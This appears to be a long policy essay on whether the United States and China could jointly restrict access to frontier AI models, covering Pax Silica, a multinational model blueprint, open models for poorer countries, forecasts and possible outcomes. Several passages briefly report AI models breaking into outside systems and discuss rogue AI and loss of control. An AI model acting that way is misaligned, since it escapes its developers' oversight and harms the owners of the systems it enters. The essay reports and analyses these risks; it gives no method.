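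In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the Pax Silica initiative, said that the United States must make American-led systems the global default. That goal is nearly the opposite of a broad joint restriction. Pax Silica's members cooperate on supply partly because they expect to use what the supply chain produces.

On November 15, 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands did not sign that day, but Helberg expected it to do so a week later with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

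Under the full text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories should work together to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy and computer networks. Technology, including software and knowledge, is sensitive if it would give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. The signatories also resolved to set up working groups, and five have been proposed. The preamble recognizes the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but no signatory promises access to any particular chip or model.

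Membership does not seem to give countries much certainty. Within a day of Singapore signing the declaration, the US Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access to chips, which requires a license for shipments to Singapore unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. Bean supports the initiative but found few tangible results, and he acknowledges criticism that it is non-binding and centered on the United States. He warns that it will fail to keep partners away from Chinese technology if they see no clear benefits.

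India, the Gulf states and parts of Southeast Asia have similar doubts. According to ORF Middle East, they based their AI plans on the expectation that China would not get advanced American chips. After the US cleared sales of H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies in May, these countries could reasonably ask what they had gained from their loyalty. The institute sees a stronger case for India and the Gulf states to form a "third pole", though it thinks they would have to do so before Washington and Beijing settle their own arrangement. A joint restriction would disappoint these countries much more than the chip sales.

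China objected to the San Francisco Declaration the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI a shared asset of humanity and said that countries should not form "exclusive groupings" or divide along ideological lines, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026). A harsher article in Science and Technology Daily, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and said that a few countries could not define AI governance for everyone. When the State Department launched Pax Silica, it had said the aim was to reduce dependence on coercive suppliers, not to isolate any one country, VOA reports.

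China's argument against exclusive groups would also apply to a broad joint restriction that it signed with the US, since a group of two is more exclusive than a group of ten. The narrow version would be easier to combine with Pax Silica. Pax Silica's working groups could agree on how to protect model weights and check customers, and China could seek similar commitments from its own partners.

### Building a model together

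The most ambitious response is for excluded countries to train their own frontier model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with real AI resources but too few to keep up alone. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, is among its 29 contributors.

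Advocates of a partnership among other countries reject three alternatives. A country that buys access to closed models can lose that access at any time. One that relies on open models stays behind the frontier, and security agencies will probably press developers to stop releasing their strongest models. If each country trains its own model, they duplicate each other's costs. Members of a partnership would split the cost of training a shared model, so each would pay less as more joined.

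The partnership would start far behind in compute. Like Pilz and colleagues, Abecassis and colleagues put the American share at 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15, and they put the EU's at 5. Their chart for October 2025 shows the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined, which is about a fourteenth of the American total and a third of the Chinese. These totals come from an Epoch AI dataset that covers only part of the world's chips, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute numbers.

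New European data centers would add to this. The blueprint counts on five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027, as well as public supercomputers such as Germany's Jupiter, which has 24,000. EU commitments come to over €20 billion. The cost of staying at the frontier is also rising:

| Projected cost in billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
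| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

The projections assume that past growth continues, by a factor of 2.4 a year for training and 1.9 a year for clusters. Abecassis and colleagues warn that this method has significant limitations and cite much higher forecasts. The figures also cover only one training run or cluster, while a developer needs many experiments and several runs to stay competitive.

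The best-known figure offered in support of the partnership is that 87 of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar either come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. That would include a French researcher who has lived in California for twenty years, or a Chinese one in Toronto, so the figure measures how many people the partnership could try to recruit, not how many would come. It also leaves out the less famous engineers who run large training jobs. The blueprint itself says that Meta seems to have struggled to reach the frontier, despite plenty of compute, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers.

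Abecassis and colleagues write in the notes that the plan depends on continued access to advanced hardware, much of which American companies sell. This is the most important assumption for a joint restriction. If Washington and Beijing wanted to enforce a broad restriction, they could stop selling chips to the partnership before the gigafactories were full. The Dutch, Japanese, South Koreans and Taiwanese could help the partnership, but they would need years to design and mass-produce a substitute for Nvidia's chips, and Washington would press them not to.

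The partnership could still train AI models under a chip embargo. If Jupiter's chips are about as fast as H100s and run at 40 percent of top speed, Jupiter could perform the 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP used to train Kimi K2.5 in a week, and 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in several laws, in about four months. A full gigafactory would need about a month to reach that threshold. Other scientists also use Jupiter, and a successful run requires people and data as well as chips. Still, existing European hardware is enough for at least one serious attempt to match an ability that the leaders reached a year or two earlier.

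If the partnership published its model's weights, the restriction would fail for every model of that ability. The blueprint instead assumes, for illustration, that members would license the models. The partnership would then become a third supplier alongside the US and China, but this would not necessarily help criminals. The two governments would have good reason to bring it into the agreement, as the nuclear exporters did with France.

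The partnership probably could not keep up with the frontier while the US and China both opposed it. But Abecassis and colleagues argue that it could give its members bargaining power without leading, and that seems right. A credible project could win them better terms of access before it finished a model.

So far, governments have taken only small steps. Canada and Germany signed a declaration of intent on AI and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) describes the Canadian developer Cohere's deal with Germany's Aleph Alpha as part of a wider effort to offer alternatives to American and Chinese AI. Neither step commits a group of governments to pay for a frontier model.

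### Countries that rely on open models

Poorer countries have the fewest options. Most have no frontier developer and depend on technology from the United States or China. Chatham House finds that many therefore put access to infrastructure, data and compute ahead of writing their own rules. Leicht thinks they have especially little leverage and that AI may disrupt the skilled digital work some were counting on for growth.

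Even the narrow version would leave other countries worse off, because it would stop new open-weight releases above the threshold. A ministry could keep using the models it had already downloaded, but they would fall further behind each year. The two governments might offer hosted access instead. A large bank in Nairobi could probably pass the customer checks and get access, but a rural clinic with a poor internet connection and no way to pay in dollars might not, even though it is no more dangerous.

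Some of these countries could withhold minerals or land for data centers. Few could do so alone without losing investment to a neighbor, so a threat to withhold a mineral would work better if several of its producers made it together. Host governments also have to consider their voters. In the Philippines, tens of thousands of people protested against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026).

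Joining China's group would be the natural choice for many countries because China offers AI partnerships, but under a joint restriction China would have to withhold the same models as the United States. Most of these countries could not afford a frontier model even if they shared the cost. They would gain more from a narrow threshold for restricting models. If it covered only dangerous abilities, developers could keep publishing models with those abilities reduced, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Such models would still suit users like clinics, which do not need a model that can hack into a power company.

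### The objection of principle

Even if the restriction worked, the US and Chinese governments would be deciding who may use a technology that people in other countries need for medicine, education and ordinary business. The people excluded would have had no vote in either country and no part in the negotiations. A government normally has some claim to its citizens' obedience because they can influence it, or at least because it protects them, but neither government would have that claim over people in other countries.

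The restriction could also make other countries less free. Abecassis and colleagues warn that states with frontier AI could threaten to cut off the countries that depend on them, copy their data, or build their own values into the models. They point out that, unlike a company that can change suppliers, a citizen cannot opt out of a tax office or health service that runs on a foreign model. Today a country facing such a threat from Washington can turn to a Chinese model, but a broad joint restriction would take away that choice.

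Each government would have to control its own people to keep foreigners out. Developers would need to check every user's identity, and officials would need to know which models anyone planned to publish. A government could use the same powers to deny access to a newspaper or opposition party it disliked. In June, the American order aimed at foreigners led Anthropic to switch off Fable and Mythos for Americans as well. The danger of abuse is greater in China, where courts and newspapers can do little to stop the Communist Party from using restricted models for surveillance. The public in both countries would also know less about what their governments could do with the best models, because fewer outsiders could study them.

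One reply is that wide availability also harms people who had no say in it. If a criminal uses a published model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital never agreed to let a company in California or Hangzhou publish that model. Publishing weights is also a decision that a few people make for everyone, and nobody can reverse it. This is a strong argument against publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, but it does not justify refusing access to a foreign hospital that can show who it is and what it wants the model for.

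Another reply is that the two countries can share access without sharing weights. Hosted access would give that hospital most of the benefit while the developer could still stop an attacker. But the hospital would remain dependent, since the developer's government could also cut it off. A treaty could require several months' notice and an independent review before any non-emergency cutoff. The supplier could also install a sealed copy of the model in a secure data center in the customer's country, so that no one abroad could easily switch it off. This would be safe only if the data center could keep even the host government from taking the weights, and existing chips may not be secure enough for that.

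### Duties to those outside

The two governments could also accept duties in return for their privileged position, as the nuclear powers did. The nuclear powers gave security assurances in addition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promises of civilian technology and disarmament. In 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain said they would seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear member of the treaty with nuclear weapons. In 1995 all five recognized nuclear powers renewed assurances that they would not use nuclear weapons against such members, though all except China made exceptions.

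These assurances were weak because each of the five could veto action by the Security Council. Ukraine received further assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain in 1994, when it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, but Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. A similar promise not to use restricted AI against excluded countries would be even harder to rely on, because both governments spy through computer networks and can often hide who carried out an attack.

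A duty to repair software would be more credible than a promise not to spy, because outsiders could easily see whether the fixes arrived. American and Chinese developers could use their restricted models to find flaws in programs used worldwide, then publish the fixes. Mythos has already done this for Firefox, whose users benefit even if their country has no access to the model. The two governments could also promise to help any country that suffered a major AI-enabled attack, and outsiders could easily see whether they kept that promise.

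The nuclear treaty also gave its non-nuclear members a say, which a two-country AI agreement would not give the countries it excludes. Non-nuclear members chose to sign the treaty, some under heavy pressure, and could leave with three months' notice. They sit on the board of the IAEA, which oversees inspections. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, so in 1995 the nuclear powers needed the other members' support to extend it. Those members agreed to make it permanent and so gave up much of their leverage. An AI agreement could give excluded countries seats on the body that sets the threshold, and could expire after a few years unless most of them voted to renew it. The US and China would dislike such a vote, but without it the excluded countries would have little reason to help enforce the agreement and strong reasons to work around it.

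## Why the deal is called underrated, and why it is called unlikely

Most published judgments about a US-China AI deal are about cooperation in general or a slowdown in development, and few are about denying AI to others. Objections to a slowdown may not apply to a restriction on access. For example, Trump has refused to slow American developers, but a joint restriction on access would let them build as fast as they liked.

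Some observers took a middle position before the September summit. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that cooperation on its most dangerous risks might be possible. The full title of the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) adds, "Don't count them out either." A narrow joint restriction aimed at criminals and terrorists would fit the kind of cooperation Campbell described.

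### Two leaders and two countries

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and can settle matters that their ministries cannot. Brundage and Werner argued in 2025 that an AI deal could define the legacy of Trump, who had promised to be a peacemaker. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI told Fortune that the two leaders could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

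Xi has his own reasons to bargain while Trump is in office. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Beijing sees Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero called Trump "Xi's best option" because China needs to stop further export controls.

The leaders' friendship has so far produced few detailed terms. When they met in Shenzhen, their governments had not yet finished a deal to cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade each. Guo Shan of Hutong Research asked how the two sides could discuss anything broader if they could not deliver that. The incident channel was not working either, and the two governments relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi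 meeting* (2026). The presidents could announce an AI restriction quickly, but carrying it out would take years of testing models and checking customers.

The small number of parties is a better reason for optimism. *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), an article in The Economist, argues that only the United States and China have real regulatory clout because together they hold most of the world's frontier computing power. American officials therefore favor a bilateral approach, while China officially prefers the United Nations. An agreement between two parties is also easier to police than one among ten, since each party knows who broke the rules. But having only two parties also makes the agreement fragile, because it ends if either one leaves.

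### Fear after the incidents of 2026

The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published two weeks before the Washington summit, argues that the two governments need only understand how much they could both lose, and do not have to trust each other. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

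The think tank also says Beijing has a selfish reason to agree. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the party probably expects such a model to come from an American company under pressure from competitors and investors. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a trip to China on which they presented loss of control as a shared risk.

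But fear of losing control is a weak reason to turn customers away. The calls from AI companies are also a weak argument for restricting access, because they are for slower development, not fewer customers.

Support for denial rests on fear of misuse, and there is some evidence that this fear lasted through the summer. Hass and Chan report in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* that Treasury officials spoke before the Beijing summit of cooperating on "security and threats from nonstate actors". In late August, Bessent still described an agenda that reportedly included guardrails to keep powerful models from such groups. The aim therefore disappeared from the public agenda only in the last weeks before the September texts. The Carnegie Endowment had predicted in May that Chinese models would soon have cyber abilities and pose risks comparable to those of Mythos.

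### Restrictions that already exist

Each country has begun to restrict access on its own. The Center for American Progress calls the American review of new models a secret, de facto licensing system and argues that the rapid change in policy shows the US government is willing to act.

Around the start of September, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many analysts took as Beijing's conditions for talks. In it, CCTV asked the United States to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition and to prove that any rules would also bind American companies. The think tank also cites a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of abilities that could cause serious harm. That is closer to a joint restriction than anything in the September texts, although a broadcaster's post does not commit the government.

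The think tank believes the United States has already mostly met the second condition. This seems generous, because the American review is voluntary, its terms are secret, and a new Illinois law will not require independent audits of frontier models until January 2028. Chinese officials could reasonably reply that they cannot tell what the American rules are or whether they work.

### Mutual suspicion

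The National Institute for Public Policy paper that accuses China of planning to cheat also rejects the whole idea of arms control for AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a category error. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, so inspectors would have nothing to count. They want the United States to deny chips, software and cloud computing to China and its partners by itself, and they put the chance that a treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero". (By their own account, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing the argument about inspections.)

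Dodge and Hochberg's objection applies well to limits on development, but less to a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models, because everyone can see a published model. They do not consider an agreement that only restricts access, though they call it incredibly important to find some way to control the spread of cutting-edge capability.

Some people doubt China's ability to enforce rules as well as its honesty. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Chinese AI enforcement as selective campaigns run by regulators who may lack the independence to uphold national law consistently, let alone a treaty. But a campaign may be enough to stop a few large developers from publishing their models' weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' cyber abilities within weeks of a draft rule. Regulators who work in bursts would find it harder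 to keep checking thousands of customers.

Others question whether China is serious about AI safety. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, told The Economist that Chinese statements of concern about AI safety are performative. Chris McGuire wrote that China's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety "is low", although he thinks the biggest risks will eventually require cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

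The 2024 Geneva talks support the skeptics. People familiar with the talks told The Economist that China sent political officials, who refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its chip controls. Two years later China agreed to a dialogue even though the Americans kept those controls out of the September negotiations. Beijing has apparently relaxed its condition for talking, but that does not show it would comply with a restriction.

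Chinese strategists have the opposite suspicion, that a deal would hold China in second place. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment says they generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior partner, partly because of the unequal treaties that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century. Fudan University describes Washington's debate as a choice between keeping American dominance and preventing China from catching up. A test of dangerous abilities that applied equally to both countries would meet part of this objection, but the chip controls would remain, and many Chinese officials would still see the agreement as one more restriction.

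### Trump and the wish to win

In April 2026, Bessent told the Wall Street Journal that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over". On September 8 he said the United States could not pause because the Chinese would not. Six days later Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In a later address to the UN General Assembly, he rejected the AI companies' calls for international cooperation, according to *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, an Indian Express article by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution.

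These statements make a pacing agreement very unlikely while Trump is president. They are weaker evidence against a narrow restriction on access, which would barely affect his policy of exporting American AI.

Confidence in winning the AI race could still prevent a narrow deal, because a government that sees its technological lead as the best defense has little reason to offer China concessions in return for cooperation. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that American developers' lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times.

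It is unclear how much protection that lead provides. In June 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the lead to be about two months at the start of 2027 on each of three measures. That spring, the US government had estimated that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind. Even eight months is short compared with the time it takes to repair old software in hospitals and banks.

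Chinese experts tend to think of AI as a source of economic growth, more like nuclear power than nuclear weapons. This view makes a deal on the pace of development easier for them to discuss, but also makes them less willing to withhold AI from customers.

### Congress and the companies

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, and the new members take their seats in January. Guo Shan told CNA that Trump now has less room to deliver what he promises. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects a more tit-for-tat relationship once the new Congress meets. One possible cause is the MATCH Act, a bill that would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Lee calls such measures a "pretty big red line" for Beijing.

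How much Congress matters depends on the form of the agreement. A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, and therefore support from both parties. Trump could sign an executive agreement without the Senate, but he would probably still need a new law to bar companies from serving foreign customers or publishing model weights. He also could not offer China chips that Congress had banned from sale there.

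Democratic control of Congress would leave the prospects for a deal uncertain. The Center for American Progress, which is close to the party, made one of the fullest cases for talks, but it also accuses Beijing of a long record of taking foreign companies' intellectual property. A Democratic Congress might support both safety talks and tighter chip controls, and China would like only the talks.

American companies disagree among themselves. After the release of Kimi K3, the Trump administration reportedly considered acting against Chinese open-weight models. American technology companies pushed back strongly, and the administration left those models out of its review framework. As a result, Chinese models face fewer restrictions in the United States than American models do. Companies that build products on free Chinese models would object even more strongly to a deal that ended the supply.

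OpenAI and Anthropic would lose much less because their best models are already closed, and a ban on open releases would remove some of their cheapest competitors. Their support would therefore make other companies suspicious. MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid this fight by keeping open-source policy out of the talks.

A joint restriction does have one advantage for companies. Reddy describes a trap in which companies and countries cannot hold back because of their rivals. A rule covering every leading developer in both countries would keep a cautious company from losing its customers to a careless one.

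### A promise that outlasts a president

In Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi that the two countries would get along while both men were "in charge of things". Chinese officials have reason to worry about what will happen after Trump's term ends in January 2029. They also remember that in 2018 he withdrew the US from the Iran nuclear agreement, which China had helped to negotiate.

They have doubts about the present administration too. Guo told CNA that the scandal over Nvidia chips that allegedly ended up in China had probably made talks on AI safety less likely. She says Beijing sees infighting in Washington and does not know whom to talk to.

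Ending early would do less damage to an access agreement than to most others. If the next president canceled it, Chinese developers could immediately publish the models they had withheld. China would have lost some influence abroad in the meantime, but nothing permanent. Washington would be worse off if it had supplied chips in exchange, since it could not take them back. A renewable two-year agreement with no large upfront concessions would not require either government to rely on whoever wins the 2028 election.

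A dispute over Taiwan could end the cooperation at any time. In 2022 China broke off climate talks with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited the island. Crisis lines between the two countries also have a poor record. China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Nuclear cooperation between the US and the Soviet Union survived some crises of this kind. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the US Senate's approval of the Non-Proliferation Treaty only until the following March. But American and Soviet troops did not fight each other in that crisis. A war over Taiwan would probably end any written AI agreement and would also threaten the factories that make nearly all the leading chips.

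### What forecasters expect

The most relevant forecast is a Metaculus question, "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" In early June 2026, 144 forecasters put the chance at 9 percent. That is within the range of probabilities that supporters of Plan A, the proposal for a verified slowdown, give for something like their plan.

Two older Metaculus questions concern treaties that control or monitor AI development. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is about whether the United States and China will sign one. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) is stricter, because a country can sign a treaty and never ratify it. The August figures below come from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*.

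| Event | Date of forecast | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries sign a treaty | January 2025 | 35% | 59% |
| Both countries sign a treaty | August 2025 | 26% | 40% |
| Both countries are party to a treaty | July 2025 | 19% | 30% |
| Both countries are party to a treaty | August 2025 | 16% | 25% |

The estimates fell during 2025, but only about 20 to 25 people contributed to most of them, so the arrival of a few pessimists could explain the drop. All these forecasts, including the one from June 2026, came before the break-in at Hugging Face and the September summit.

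None of the questions is about denying access to outsiders, so an agreement that restricted customers' access but left development free would not count toward the 9 percent. Such a restriction would be easier to verify than a limit on development, which makes it more likely, but far fewer people are asking for one, so its probability could still be below 9 percent.

Two American officials who prepared for the May summit in Beijing also thought it unlikely to produce substantive commitments on AI, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*, and it produced none.

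History gives a rough idea of how long an agreement might take. *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses researcher Oliver Guest's 2023 estimate that the two countries could negotiate oversight of AI development about four years after their policy elites became seriously alarmed. If the alarm began in July 2026, which is debatable, that would mean an agreement in 2030, under another American president. The post's own first guess was one to two years of negotiation, which would fit within Trump's term. The shorter estimate may suit a narrow access agreement better, because it has fewer terms to settle than oversight of development.

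### Five outcomes, from easiest to hardest

Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told The Economist that real momentum usually comes only after a tragic accident. He cited the global standards that followed the Bhopal chemical disaster of 1984 and the Chernobyl meltdown of 1986. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months of Chernobyl, but didn't adopt one on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994. After a serious AI accident, governments might likewise set up a warning system quickly and leave restrictions for later.

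| Outcome | Main obstacle | Event that would make it more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Working incident channel | No agreed triggers | An AI agent from one country damages computers in the other |
| Shared tests | Secrecy about methods | Washington publishes its review framework |
| Lasting parallel restriction | Each country can win the customers the other refuses | Beijing denies an export license for a leading open-weight model |
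| Written agreement to deny access | Chips, exports and China's promises to poorer countries | Criminals use a downloaded model to do serious damage in both countries |
| Verified limits on development | Intrusive inspections and fear of second place | A developer loses control of a model and its own country suffers a disaster |

The incident channel comes first because both governments have already agreed to it and it costs them little.

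Shared tests are harder, but the two countries could use the same tests without exchanging the results. Ding notes that data for monitoring safety is hard to separate from data that helps developers, so keeping results private would reduce the fear of leaks. Reddy points out that common methods could also settle what counts as a reportable incident, which would help the channel work. The testers would have to take part in the talks. Participants in past unofficial dialogues say the necessary technical experts were often absent, and MacCarthy and Schonander want official delegations to include them. Lawsuits already seek to make the American framework public.

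Parallel restriction looks easier than it is because parts of it already exist. Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thinks that if officials in both countries read the same technical papers, each side may take reasonable measures without coordinating. That could explain how such restrictions begin but not why they would last, since Washington soon withdrew its June curbs. If China refused to license a popular model, that would be better evidence of lasting restraint, because Beijing would be giving up influence it values.

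The damage would have to occur in both countries to produce a written agreement. If criminals used a Chinese open-weight model against American hospitals alone, Washington might respond with sanctions. If they attacked only Chinese hospitals, Beijing could close its own developers' models without asking the United States for anything. An attack on both would give each government a reason to want a commitment from the other, and Trump could present an agreement against terrorists as a personal success.

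Verified limits would require the most from both governments. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors from each country approve the other's larger training runs, and neither leader has shown any interest in that. Another theft or hack would probably not change their minds, because they would mainly see it as a sign that the wrong people had the technology. To accept inspections, they would have to conclude that advanced AI was dangerous even when they controlled it themselves.
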